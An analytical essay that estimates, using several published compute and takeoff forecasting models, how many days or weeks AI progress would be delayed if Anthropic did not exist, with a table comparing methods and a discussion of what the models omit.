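The slowdown formula makes the delay grow for as long as Anthropic is missing, but another model suggests that it might level off. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that chips, rather than researchers, limit the search for better algorithms. Since METR's time horizons and OpenAI's research compute have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would too.

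They checked part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute but leveled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the check decisive, because it covers only two families.

OpenAI expected its spending on computing to grow more slowly after about 2028. In one model, that slowdown means AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years.

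Anthropic's absence would matter much less if it only reduced the stock of chips. Suppose frontier labs had 8% fewer chips from now on, as they would if Anthropic's share were a fifth and r were 0.6. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the labs would reach any given number of chips 32 days later than they otherwise would. In the long run, everything in the model would also happen 32 days late, whatever the value of b. The delay would stop growing because a lab that has made less progress also has easier ideas left to find.

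The delay would be longer if Anthropic's orders make the world's chip production grow faster. In an earlier example, chip sales would grow about 2.4-fold a year without Anthropic instead of 2.5-fold. If research compute lost the same fraction of its growth every year, time horizons would grow about 4.5% more slowly. Three years of progress would then take about two months longer, and the delay wouldn't level off. It would be longer still if chip production grew more slowly for other reasons, since the labs would need more time to replace the missing chips.

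### From compute caps to a missing lab

The AI Futures Project has also simulated a large cut in research compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of chips that AI companies may use for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (another name for a fast takeoff) by a year. Without a cap, the company in their example uses 64% of its chips for this research, so the cap would cut its research compute by about three quarters.

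In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) expect a compute cap to slow progress at once and a waiting period before deployment to have more of its effect over the long term. Anthropic's absence would be more like a cap, since other labs would have fewer research chips from the start but could use their own models freely.

Losing 8% would be a much smaller cut, however. Going from 64% to 15% halves research compute about twice, which works out to 174 days of delay per halving. Losing 8% is about an eighth of a halving, so the delay would be about three weeks if it is proportional to the number of halvings.

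*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a shorter delay. In its main scenario, AI takes about 18 months to go from fully automating coding to surpassing human scientists in every field, while computing power doubles every six months. Cutting research compute by 8% throughout would add about two weeks. The table compares this with the other two methods, assuming that Anthropic has a fifth of the labs' research compute and that every lab's work contributes to the frontier. None of these authors has published such estimates for Anthropic.

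| Replacement share (r) | Research compute lost | 18-month takeoff | Scaled from the 15% cap | Chips growing 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 39 days | 56 days | 85 days |
| 0.3 | 14% | 26 days | 38 days | 58 days |
| 0.6 | 8% | 14 days | 21 days | 32 days |
| 0.85 | 3% | 5 days | 8 days | 12 days |

The three methods' results differ by a little more than a factor of two, mostly because the methods assume different rates of growth. When chips and AI are improving very fast, labs soon make up for the missing chips, so the 18-month takeoff gives the shortest delays.

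The middle column is probably the least reliable, because it extrapolates from a rough estimate for a huge cut to a small one. If small cuts do proportionally less harm than large ones, as they do in some models, the column's figure for an r of 0.6 would be closer to two weeks than three.

### What the simulations leave out

The table accounts only for lost chips. If rivals would also not have hired all of Anthropic's researchers, the figures in the first two columns should be somewhat higher, up to about double if the frontier lost researchers and chips in the same proportion. The third column would change less, because in that model only chips limit research.

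It also assumes that rivals do the same amount of research with their own chips whether or not they compete with Anthropic. With an r of 0.6, the last column gives 32 days. That figure rises to 49 days if rivals would do 5% less research of their own without Anthropic, and falls to 16 days if they would do 5% more. So even a small reaction from rivals could change the result as much as the choice of model does.

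Transfers of chips are a bigger problem because they can turn a delay into an advance. In the earlier example, the leading rival has 30% of all research compute and would get half of the chips that Anthropic's rivals took over. With r at 0.6, its research compute would rise by a fifth. If its progress depended only on its own chips, the last column's method would put the frontier about ten weeks ahead of today's, rather than a month behind. The AI Futures model follows a leading project and treats its chip supply as an input, so anyone using it to simulate Anthropic's absence would first have to choose how many of Anthropic's chips that project would get.

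*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists other omissions. Its model doesn't treat a shortage of training data separately from progress in algorithms. It also leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This last omission matters for Anthropic because its sales pay for chips that arrive years later. If Claude's revenue leads to more chip factories in 2028, a simulation that takes chip supply as given will leave out that effect, however well it describes the research those chips make possible.
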